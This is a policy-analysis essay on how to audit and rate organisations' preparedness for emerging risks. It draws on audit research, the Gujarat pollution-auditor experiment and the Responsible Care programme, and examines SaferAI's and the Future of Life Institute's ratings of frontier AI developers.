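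Hudson's ladder makes this harder, because staff are free to break rules at both the bottom and the top. In the squadron survey, the lowest level described people who ignore rules if they can get away with it, while at the highest level managers trust crews to recognise when following a rule would be less safe. An assessor therefore has to judge people's reasons, and an investigator who already knows the outcome will find it hard to do that fairly.

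Inquiries are still worth taking seriously despite the risk of hindsight bias. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, point out that a chain of events may seem more likely afterwards because the people who assessed it beforehand were too optimistic. They might have assumed, for example, that safety features would work and that staff would follow emergency procedures. Hindsight also doesn't change the facts, such as that the risk meeting on Snorre Alpha did not take place. We can only guess whether the meeting would have caught the problem.

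Selection is a bigger obstacle to drawing general conclusions. Inquiries are held after accidents, so they leave out the well-rated organisations that had none. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 sites have a good rating and a 1% chance of a serious accident each year, while the other 200 have a poor rating and a 2% chance. On average, well-rated sites will have eight accidents a year and poorly rated sites will have four. Two-thirds of the accidents will happen at well-rated sites, even though each of those sites has half the risk of a poorly rated one. Someone who collected only these accidents could easily conclude that the ratings were worthless.

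Lists of warning signs have the same weakness. In *Improving resilience to major safety events by analysing case studies*, Taylor, Carhart and colleagues found similar organisational and cultural problems behind twelve disasters in different industries. Those problems may well be worth fixing, but to know whether they predict disasters, researchers would also have to count the organisations that have them but never have a disaster.

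### What auditors look at

Safety auditors do much the same work as the assessors in a maturity appraisal. Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024), in *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, searched 44 reports on major accidents for statements about what an audit could have done differently. According to the investigators, some auditors had misjudged how serious a threat was, or had not dealt adequately with known problems that were getting worse. Others had concentrated on paperwork rather than operations. Some audits had "failed silently", missing a threat while praising the organisation's performance.

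An audit that fails without any visible sign is especially hard to guard against, because until something goes wrong its report looks just like a report on a safe organisation. But this study also has the problems of hindsight and selection. All 44 reports followed accidents, so they cannot be used to estimate how often audits miss something important.

Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae avoided that problem in another study, *Audit masquerade*, by starting from audits instead of accidents. They examined 327 corrective actions, which are changes that auditors ask an organisation to make. According to The Safety of Work, a podcast on which Hutchinson discussed the research, the connection between audits and physical improvements in safety was weak. For example, if a scaffold has no guard rail, an auditor could ask for a guard rail, which would stop people falling, or for a better scaffold inspection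 form, which wouldn't. Either request would count as one corrective action.

Bateman, who edits a New Zealand safety magazine, summarised the research as finding that audits were poor at detecting the weak signals that warn of disaster. That is worrying for anyone who hopes to audit preparedness for emerging risks, because weak signals may be the only warning available. Hutchinson's own answer to whether audits improve safety was "Possibly, but it depends."

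In *Twice as likely to die*, Wassenaar (2024) blames part of the problem on generic criteria. An audit that does not fit an organisation's particular risks can lead to corrective actions that miss its real problems. The title refers to New Zealand's workplace death rate, which is about twice Australia's. The two countries differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weak evidence about auditing, but the point about generic criteria does not depend on it. An assessor who applied one maturity model to every AI developer would have to watch for the same problem.

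Sometimes auditors find the right problem and nobody acts. HSM's *Why safety audits fail* criticises audit reports in which the columns for who will act, and by when, are empty. Even when people act, the action may not be enough. In May 2010 Statoil had a serious incident with a well on another platform, Gullfaks C, and the Norwegian regulator ordered follow-up studies. The research institute IRIS carried out one of them and examined, among other questions, why measures taken after earlier incidents, including the Snorre Alpha blowout, had not had the desired effect. An assessor who asked in 2009 whether Statoil had responded to the blowout could truthfully have recorded that it had.

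### How paper compliance arises without lies

Paper compliance can be fraud, in which a company writes down things it knows to be untrue, but honest staff can also produce it. Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, distinguish activities meant to manage safety, such as writing plans and holding audits, from the actual prevention of injuries. They argue that these activities may help prevent injuries, but that this is only part of their purpose.

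Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2022), in *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks*, explain how the two can come apart. They call a document an "enabling device" if it allows work to start, for example because a contract requires a risk assessment first. The document may then encourage people to believe that someone has dealt with the risk when nobody has. An invented AI developer shows how this could happen with emerging risks:

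1. The developer's policy forbids releasing a model until staff have written an assessment of emerging risks. This is a sensible rule, but it also makes the document something that the company needs in order to release its product.
2. A small team has a week to write the assessment. They start from the one for the previous model, because nobody objected to it, and update it. They write that they have found no evidence of new risks, which is true, although they have had little time to look.
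3. An executive reads this as meaning that there are no new risks, and approves the release.
4. A month later, another team connects the model to new tools. The policy does not say that this requires a new assessment, so nobody writes one.
5. An assessor visits and finds a signed assessment for every release. Two of them have no review date. The developer adds a box for the date to its template, and the assessor marks the problem as solved.
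6. The developer's maturity level goes up. Its managers conclude that emerging risks are under control, and they turn down the team's request for more staff.

The company's ability to notice a new danger has not improved since the first step, even though nobody has lied and the assessor has applied the criteria correctly. It may have got worse, because the managers now have a reason to stop worrying. Hutchinson and colleagues describe similar effects. Writing an assumption down makes it seem more real and lets people feel that they have solved a problem without solving it. In time, they start managing the document instead of the risk.

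Their paper is theoretical, so it does not show how common this is. The accident reports and the study of corrective actions make individual steps plausible, particularly the fifth, but none of them traces the whole chain in one organisation.

Wassenaar recommends that auditors observe work, talk to groups of workers and compare what they learn with the written procedures. This would expose a procedure that nobody follows, but it would be less useful if staff followed a procedure that did not cover the danger. An auditor who asked for the minutes of the risk meeting on Snorre Alpha would have learned that it never took place. But if the planners had met for ten minutes and nobody had mentioned the holes in the casing, the well would still have blown out, and the auditor would have found minutes in the file.

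## What experiments and incentive theory say about scores that carry rewards

Sociologists and economists have each tried to explain why organisations do the part of a job that an auditor can see, such as keeping minutes, and neglect the rest.

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many of their formal structures because the society around them regards those structures as proper. An AI developer might set up a risk committee because investors and officials expect one, and the committee will give the company legitimacy whether or not it finds a risk. The company may then keep the committee apart from its daily work, which sociologists call decoupling. Meyer and Rowan write that "a logic of confidence and good faith" takes the place of inspection and evaluation, meaning that people assume their colleagues are doing their jobs.

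Meyer and Rowan contrast such organisations with those whose structure comes mainly from the demands of technical work. Customers complain about faulty brakes, so a factory that makes them can't keep quality control separate from production for long. A risk assessment draws no such complaints for missing something that hasn't happened yet. If the theory is right, decoupling should be easier in risk anticipation than in most other work. However, the theory gives no estimate of how common decoupling is, and a committee that a company sets up for show may still get a chair who takes it seriously.

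### Paying for part of the job

In the economists' version, an employee has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. Teachers who are paid for their pupils' marks in one test, for example, have a reason to neglect whatever the test leaves out. Holmstrom and Milgrom used this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) to explain why an employer might sensibly pay a fixed wage even when good measures of output exist and staff respond strongly to incentives.

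A simple example shows how this could affect a maturity score. Suppose that an AI developer's risk team has ten hours a week to divide between writing documents (d hours) and searching for new dangers (s hours). The assessor sees the documents more easily than the search, so the score is:

score = 0.8d + 0.2s

Each point earns the company a reward, b, which could be a contract, a better reputation or, where the law attaches penalties to AI frameworks, a lower risk of a fine. An hour of search is also worth v to the company, because it might prevent something costly. The documents are worth nothing apart from the score. An hour spent on documents therefore brings in 0.8b, and an hour spent on search brings in 0.2b + v. Search is worth more only while v is greater than 0.6b. If v is 3, the company gains most by having the team search while the reward is below 5 per point and spend all its time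 on documents once the reward is above 5.

| Reward per point | Value of ten hours of documents | Value of ten hours of search | What the team does | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 | Searches | 2 |
| 4 | 32 | 38 | Searches | 2 |
| 6 | 48 | 42 | Writes documents | 8 |

The score rises from 2 to 8 just as all searching stops, so an outsider who saw only the scores would think the company had become four times as good.

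Rewards can sometimes help. Suppose that the team could also spend its hours on new products, which are worth 3.5 an hour to the company. Without a reward it will do no searching, because an hour of search is worth only 3. A reward between 2.5 and 5 per point makes search the best use of its time, and a higher reward makes documents the best use. But if product work is worth more than 4 an hour, no reward will produce any search, because any reward large enough to make search better than product work makes documents better than both.

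The sudden switch at 5 comes from assuming that every hour of search is worth the same. In practice the first few hours are probably the most valuable, so a team would shift its effort gradually. It matters more that the two tasks compete for the same ten hours. A company that can hire more people might do more of both. To allow for this, drop the ten-hour limit and let the cost of effort be ½d² + ½s² + cds, where c measures how much more expensive one task becomes when the company does more of the other. If the company does some of each, its best amount of search is:

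s = (v + 0.2b − 0.8cb) / (1 − c²)

A higher reward now increases search if c is below 0.25 and reduces it if c is above 0.25. With no interference (c = 0) and v still at 3, raising the reward from 0 to 6 increases search from 3 to 4.2. Whether a higher reward reduces search therefore depends on how easily a company can expand its risk work. A small team with a release date next week has little room to expand it, while a rich company with months to prepare may have more.

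A better score also helps. If search has a weight of w in the score and documents have the rest, then with the ten-hour limit and v at 3, the team keeps searching up to these rewards:

| Weight on search | Highest reward at which the team still searches |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 7.5 |
| 0.4 | 15 |
| 0.5 or more | No limit |

However, an assessor can't improve a score just by announcing new weights. If any company that can describe a search earns the points for search, adding more of those points rewards documentation. The added points reward real searches only if the assessor can tell a search from a meeting labeled as one.

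### Auditors who answer to someone else

The assessor in the example scores honestly, but assessors have incentives too. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on assessors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and fresh certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify an auditor who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

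The experiment covered 473 plants. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half of them for a reformed system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- The auditor's fee came from a central pool. It was 45,000 rupees, enough to pay for the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges went back to a random 20% of the readings and measured the same pollutants in the same places, usually within a couple of weeks.
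- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the colleges. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To see how auditors behaved under the old system, the colleges also made unannounced checks at some of the other plants. Auditors there had reported 93% of plants as meeting the limit for particles in chimney smoke. According to the colleges, 59% were over it. The auditors' figures also clustered in a narrow band just below the limit, where a reading counts as a pass without looking suspiciously good:

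| Share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Colleges |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the reform did not work simply by attracting more honest auditors. But the table shows that auditors under the new rules still reported far too many readings just under the limit.

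Six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The improvement was mostly in water pollution, and mostly at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the effect. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were real.

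The plants probably cleaned up because they expected the regulator to act on truthful reports. In the year before the trial, it had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten, and it reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. Honest auditing might have achieved much less under a regulator that ignored the reports.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so the trial can't show which of them produced the results. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, a higher fee alone would achieve little if a plant could still dismiss an auditor who gave it a bad report.

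This is the best evidence that changing who pays and checks assessors can make them score more honestly. It applies most directly to results that someone else can measure again. If an AI developer reports that a model failed a test of its ability to help with cyberattacks, a second team can repeat the test, but that team has nothing comparable to measure when the developer reports that it looked for unknown dangers and found none. Planting a problem might get around this. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman in which the person in charge secretly changes something and checks whether the agent reports it.

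### Scores that managers did not know about

The best evidence in favour of scoring practices comes from a survey of ordinary management. In *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices across Firms and Countries*, Bloom and Van Reenen (2007) designed an interview that later became the World Management Survey. According to CEPR, a network of economists, the interviewer scores 18 practices from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), much as an assessor using a maturity model would.

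Unlike an appraisal, this procedure scores managers without their knowledge. A post titled *How Management Practices Differ Across Firms and Countries* quotes Bloom and Van Reenen's explanation that interviewers tell managers only that the interview is about management practices, and never show them the scoring grid. The interviewers don't know how well the firm is performing. They also ask open questions. A manager can guess the right answer to "Do you monitor production every day?", but guessing is harder when the manager has to describe how the plant monitors production.

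Bloom and Van Reenen tested reliability by repeating the interview at 64 firms with a different interviewer and a different manager, usually at another plant. The two scores had a correlation of about 0.73, which suggests that only about a quarter of the variation in scores was noise. This is a harder test than the ISO/IEC 15504 trials, in which both groups of assessors had heard the same interviews.

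Among the 732 American and European manufacturers in the original study, firms with higher scores were also more productive, more profitable and more likely to survive. *Management Practice & Productivity* (Bloom, Dorgan and colleagues, 2007) found the same general pattern in more than 4,000 manufacturing operations in Europe, the United States and Asia. But these comparisons can't show that the management practices caused the success, because successful firms may simply be able to afford better managers.

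In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues report a randomised trial at large textile firms in India. IPA's *Impact of Management Consulting on Firm Productivity in India* puts the sample at 17 firms and dates the work to 2008–2011. Management consultants gave every plant a diagnosis. They also gave some plants, chosen at random, months of free help in carrying out the recommendations. According to Innovation Growth Lab's trials database, the help reduced quality defects by about a third and inventory by about a sixth, and it increased output by 9%. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year, and within three years the firms that had received help were opening more plants.

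The experiment covered only seventeen firms, and its estimate was not very stable. In an earlier version of the paper, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2011) put the productivity gain at 11%. But random assignment rules out the explanation that better firms chose better practices, and people can count defects and stocks. Few maturity models in the software and safety literature have support this strong for the premise that better practices produce better results.

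The trial offers less support for appraisals on their own. Plants that received only a diagnosis typically did not adopt the more complex practices, such as daily meetings about quality, and a maturity appraisal usually provides little more than a diagnosis.

The incentive example leaves out companies that don't know what search is worth. The Indian owners stood to gain about $325,000 a year from practices they had not adopted, and Bloom, Eifert and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle was a lack of information. An AI developer might likewise neglect risk search because its managers underestimate what a good search would find. Good advice could then increase search even if scores carried no reward.

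The survey's success is weaker evidence about scores with consequences, because no manager gained anything by scoring well, so b in the example was zero. The practices also benefited the firm itself within months. Scur, Ohlmacher and Van Reenen (2024) found that the link between structured management and firm size was stronger in countries with more open markets, and they suggest that competition there allows well-managed firms to grow. Competition may instead hold back better-prepared AI developers if searching for dangers delays their product releases.

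An assessor of AI developers could borrow the open questions and the repeat interviews with different people, but the secrecy would be hard to keep. Staff at a company whose licence depended on a rating would know they were being rated, and by the second year they would know the questions.

### Responsible Care and two kinds of harm

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and public opinion turned against the whole chemical industry. At the end of the decade, the industry's main American trade association responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which became a condition of membership. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe the programme's six codes, which contain more than 100 management practices. Like a maturity model, the codes dealt almost entirely with what firms did, not what they achieved.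 One code called for an ongoing reduction in waste but let each firm set its own target. King and Lenox point out that a firm could have complied by using less paper in its offices.

Firms assessed their own progress each year, and the chief executive signed the result. At the time of the study, the association had never expelled a member for falling short. One of its board members described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

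Membership in the programme did bring a reward. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical firm harmed other firms more after the industry's major crisis than before it, but that this harm shrank once the programme began. If outsiders could not tell firms that followed the codes from firms that only signed them, both would benefit from the better reputation.

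King and Lenox tested whether members became cleaner. They took ten years of official data on toxic emissions from 3,606 plants, weighted the chemicals by toxicity, and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry. The firms that joined were dirtier than average for their industry, and in the main analysis they also improved more slowly than firms outside the programme. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, the difference was no longer significant, but this comparison relied on the few firms that joined or left during the period. They are right to be cautious about saying that the programme did harm, partly because members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms did.

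Selection is the main difficulty here, as it was with safety certificates. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to remove it by looking for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, because it has to do part of the work anyway. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, although nothing about that plant has changed. If membership reduces pollution, emissions in Louisiana should then fall. The method fails if Dow uses what it learned in New Jersey to clean up Louisiana, but that would make the programme look better than it was.

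Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that the chemical industry's Responsible Care program did not reduce pollution from its members' plants between 1988 and 2001. Some of their early estimates showed a 7–9% increase in toxicity-weighted air pollution relative to output, and their final estimate was an increase of about 16% in total toxicity-weighted pollution. The size of the increase is uncertain, but two teams using different methods found no benefit.

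The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, got a very different result for accidents in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* They counted accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. Member plants had 1.6 of these a year per 100 plants, compared with 1.1 at other plants. But after adjusting for the kinds of firm that joined, they estimated that the programme had prevented 3 accidents a year per 100 member plants, a 69% reduction.

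The 69% reduction is probably an overestimate, and a modest benefit is more plausible. The estimate implies that without the programme the members' plants would have had 4.3 accidents a year per 100 plants, nearly four times the rate at plants outside it. Members may have run more hazardous plants, but that is a large gap for this difference to explain. The estimate was also significant only at the 10% level. When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran matched similar plants instead, they found a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

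If the programme did reduce accidents but not pollution, the incentive example may explain why. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that a firm gains a lot by preventing accidents, which raise its insurance and liability costs, and that closer attention from managers is a fairly cheap way to prevent them. Cutting pollution often requires expensive new equipment, and many of the pollutants were unregulated, so the firm gained little. In the example's terms, v was high for accidents and low for pollution, even though the codes and the self-assessment were the same for both.

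An AI developer has a reason to look for some emerging risks whatever its score. For example, it would suffer heavy losses if its own model leaked customers' data. It has less reason of its own to look for risks that would mostly harm other people, such as a model helping a stranger make a weapon years later.

The trade association eventually concluded that self-assessment was not enough. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, describe a survey that helps to explain why. The programme required members to make their safety and environmental policies public. In 1992 campaigners telephoned 192 facilities with nine questions about those policies. Only 58% responded, and only 17% of those answered all nine. The association introduced reviews by other firms in 1996. When the campaigners tried again two years later, only a quarter of facilities were willing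 and able to give the required information.

From 2005 every member needed a certificate from an outside auditor. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) compared members with other firms before and after the change, using 1,136 facilities, and found no significant effect on accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no clear average effect on emissions at 821 plants. Li and colleagues also could not find the programme's earlier effect on accidents in data from 1995 to 2010. They suggest that only the early years and early members had benefited, or that the rest of the industry had caught up.

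Outside auditors made a difference in Gujarat but apparently not in America's Responsible Care programme. The programmes differed in many ways, so any explanation is partly a guess. The most plausible is that Gujarat's auditors measured the pollution itself, while the American certifiers examined management practices. Gujarat's regulator could also cut off a plant's electricity. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, Andrew King writes that effective programmes rely on impartial checks and on either pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation. Some versions of Responsible Care still require less than this. The *Responsible Care Management Framework Brochure* (2025) from Cefic, the European industry association, offers companies a voluntary framework and a self-assessment tool.

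King and Lenox compare Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear operators assess one another's plants. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute, credits it with greatly reducing the risk of accidents, and thinks it succeeded partly because the government regulator was a "gorilla in the closet". The institute had twice shown the regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered the plant to shut down.

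## Existing ratings of frontier AI developers

Several organisations outside the AI industry rate frontier AI developers, working mostly from what the companies choose to publish. The ratings can affect a company's reputation, but no licence depends on them. Two of the most detailed ratings come from SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

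### SaferAI's yardstick

SaferAI measures companies against a framework that Campos and colleagues published in 2025. It combines established practices from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking with newer ones from AI companies. A developer that followed it would do five things:

1. Identify risks, by classifying the known ones, searching for unknown ones and working out how each could lead to harm.
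2. Set a risk tolerance, which is the most risk it will accept, stated as a probability and a severity.
3. Turn the tolerance into pairs of thresholds. A "key risk indicator" measures how dangerous a model is, and a "key control indicator" measures how well the safeguards work. If a model crosses the first threshold, the safeguards must meet the second.
4. Put the safeguards in place and keep testing them, and stop development or release if they fall short.
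5. Decide who is responsible for each risk and who checks that person's work.

Suppose a developer will accept a one in 10,000 chance per year that its model helps someone kill 1,000 people. Its analysts might conclude that once a model can answer 60% of a set of expert questions about dangerous viruses, its safeguards must fail in fewer than 1% of attempts to get round them. The developer would then have to hold back a model that answers 65% of the questions and has safeguards that fail 3% of the time.

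Every later step depends on the first. If nobody has identified a danger, a developer that follows the rest of the procedure perfectly will still have no tolerance, indicator or safeguard for it.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, turned the Campos framework into 65 weighted criteria and applied them to the frameworks of twelve companies. The criteria fall into four areas, which count equally: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Each criterion has a checklist and seven possible marks:

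| Mark | What it means |
|---|---|
| 0% | The framework does not mention the criterion |
| 10% | It barely acknowledges it |
| 25% | It partially addresses it, with few details |
| 50% | It describes a structured approach with important gaps |
| 75% | It gives substantial detail, with minor gaps |
| 90% | It gives comprehensive detail, and implementation appears complete |
| 100% | It meets the highest possible standard |

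A firm promise ("we will") gets a higher mark than a discretionary one ("we may consider"). This scoring method is close to a maturity model, since each criterion has ordered levels with descriptions written in advance. Oddly, the descriptions of the higher marks refer to how well a company has implemented a practice, although the scorers read only its framework.

One researcher gave the first marks in three of the areas, and another gave them for governance. Two more then reviewed all the marks, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. The review probably caught mistakes, but the reliability of the marks wasn't measured because no second person scored the frameworks independently. Assessors in the ISO/IEC 15504 trials did score independently.

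The frameworks are public, and Stelling and colleagues published their reasoning for all 780 marks, which runs to more than 100,000 words. A second team could therefore fill this gap quite cheaply by scoring a few of the frameworks without looking at the first team's marks and then calculating kappa. This would cost far less than sending two appraisal teams into the same software company.

### A median of 18%

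The total scores ran from 8% to 34%:

| Company | Overall | Risk governance | Risk treatment | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
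| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |

Stelling and colleagues describe their criteria as an aspirational benchmark, borrowed from industries that have had decades to develop their practices, so these figures do not mean that Anthropic is a third of the way to being prepared. An easier benchmark gives much higher scores. In the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's earlier rating of company policies, *AI Safety Policies*, Google DeepMind scored 75% even though it had not yet published a framework.

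Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company matching the best mark any of the twelve had earned on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. They take this as evidence that companies could do much better now, without waiting for new methods. This is a good argument about governance, where the combined best practice would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. Banks have long had risk committees and internal audits, so an AI company that lacks them has mostly chosen not to adopt them.

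The 54% probably somewhat overstates what one company could achieve, because taking the highest of twelve marks on each criterion also picks up any marks that were too generous. Sixteen of the highest marks came only from companies outside the five that Stelling and colleagues consider leaders in AI capabilities. The researchers suggest that such companies may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

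Small gaps between companies' scores mean little. Suppose scorers are typically off by 15 percentage points on each criterion, their mistakes are independent, and all the criteria count equally. Over 65 criteria, the mistakes largely cancel out, leaving an error of about two points in the total. That is enough to reverse the order of Anthropic and OpenAI, or of Meta and Google DeepMind, but not to explain the 14-point gap between Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

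The ranking also depends on the equal weights. Without governance, OpenAI would rank first with an average of about 33%, against 29% for Anthropic, and G42 would drop from third place to behind Meta and Google DeepMind. Nobody has shown that governance should count for a quarter of the total.

### The criterion closest to risk anticipation

Nine of the twelve companies scored 0% on identifying unknown risks, and the other three scored at most 10%. The criterion mainly covers open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for any harmful behaviour instead of checking a model for a list of known abilities. Amazon and G42 indicated that red teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA mentioned testing for "emerging risks", but no company committed to a process for finding new kinds of risk.

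The scores are useful for showing a gap in published frameworks across the industry. Because all the companies score similarly low, the scores cannot be used to compare them or predict differences between them.

The rating gives little weight to finding unknown risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) lists the weights alongside an earlier set of scores in SaferAI's structure. Unknown risks made up 20% of risk identification, which made up 25% of the total. If the later study kept those weights, a company that went from having no process for finding unknown risks to having a perfect one would gain five percentage points overall. It could gain as much by raising its governance score from 15% to 35%, for example by describing its committees and reporting lines more fully.

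A company would earn most of those five points if its own testers had enough time, resources, expertise and access to the model, and the rest if it gave outside testers similar support. As with the foresight models, a company could meet all of these sensible criteria and still find nothing.

A score of 0% also does not mean that a company never looks for new kinds of risk. Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in a 2022 research paper. Stelling and colleagues say they could not tell whether to credit such work if the company's current framework does not mention it, because it might have been a one-off experiment. In an earlier version of its framework, OpenAI promised a "dedicated workstream" for identifying new categories of risk as they emerged. It dropped the promise from the later version, and outsiders cannot tell from the document whether the work stopped too.

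The companies' scores do differ a little on two other criteria, which cover noticing new risks after a model's release. Meta scored 50% for its process of finding new kinds of risk and 75% for its plans to add them to its assessments. Cohere also scored 50% for its process, although it mostly covers security vulnerabilities. Most of the other companies scored 10% or less on both criteria. Cohere came last overall, so its total score doesn't show that it did well here.

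Meta's scores depended heavily on which category the scorers put the evidence in. Meta's framework describes workshops at which experts try to identify new catastrophic outcomes. Stelling and colleagues credited these workshops under monitoring after release. The Future of Life Institute's winter 2025 edition listed them under unknown risks, where the earlier scores had given Meta 0%. Neither choice is obviously wrong, but an outsider checking how well Meta looks for unknown risks could find 0% or 50%, depending on which line of the table they read.

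According to Stelling and colleagues, Meta's process for adding new risks starts only when a model could carry out an entire threat scenario. A model that made a new kind of attack much easier but left one difficult step to a human might not trigger it.

### What the scorers could not see

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that rating companies by their documents will give too low a score to a company with strong internal practices but a vague framework, and too high a score to one that makes detailed promises and breaks them. They give the example of xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without publishing the test results that its framework had promised.

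Stelling and colleagues also scored whether a framework described a process, not whether the process was any good. A company can earn marks for setting a threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model in time, or for hiring auditors who lack the expertise or independence to find anything. The method therefore rewards a process that exists on paper as much as one that works. Stelling and colleagues reply that a company should publish certain commitments whatever it does in private, because outsiders need something to hold it to. This is reasonable, and it makes the score a decent measure of how clearly a company has committed itself, but not of how prepared it is.

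SaferAI helped one of the twelve developers, the Emirati technology company G42, to write its framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose. Even without favouritism, a company advised by the organisation that wrote the rating criteria would know what the raters were looking for. G42 scored 90% for having a management risk committee and 90% for promising yearly external audits, and it finished third, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. The committee and audits may be excellent, but G42's advantage over those two larger developers comes entirely from governance, where a well-advised company can most easily write down what other industries already do.

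Ratings of documents also go out of date quickly. The study assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, dated May 2025. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five newer versions between February and July 2026, the first of which removed the company's promise to pause development unilaterally. SaferAI updated its online ratings in July 2026, so the study no longer contains SaferAI's latest scores.

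Comparisons over a longer period are harder still because the method has changed. *Towards quantitative AI risk management* says that SaferAI once scored companies out of 5 and counted scores above 4 as strong risk management. The first edition of its ratings, in 2024, considered all public documents, whereas the later study considered only frameworks. MLex's *AI companies' risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025) gives Meta's score as 14% in 2024 and 22% in July 2025, but some of that improvement may come from changes in the scoring.

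### Letter grades from seven reviewers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than frameworks. The Summer 2026 edition, the fourth, grades nine companies using 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The grading has four steps:

1. The institute's staff collect evidence from company documents, research papers, safety tests and journalism. For this edition they stopped on 3 June 2026.
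2. They send every company a survey of 35 questions on matters that companies rarely publish, such as how they treat whistleblowers.
3. Seven outside experts read the evidence and give each company a letter grade in each area they know about. They grade against fixed standards, but each expert decides how much weight to give the indicators within an area.
4. The institute turns the letters into numbers, with an A worth 4 and an F worth 0. It averages the experts' grades within each area and then averages the six areas.

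| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C− | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D− | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− | F | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F | No |
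| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | No |

The institute keeps individual grades confidential so that reviewers can be candid, but this means outsiders cannot check how much the reviewers agreed. Google DeepMind's C for safety frameworks could mean every reviewer gave it a C, or half gave it an A and half an F. The written comments suggest some disagreement. For example, when companies had published almost nothing about whistleblowing, some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others noted that there were also no reports of retaliation. The institute could publish the spread of grades in each area without revealing who gave which, so that readers could judge whether a gap such as the one between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is meaningful.

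Letter grades can exaggerate small changes. OpenAI's overall score fell from 2.31 in the winter 2025 edition to 2.28 in the summer 2026 edition, which lowered its grade in the scorecard from C+ to C, although the grade is still C+ in the new edition's text.

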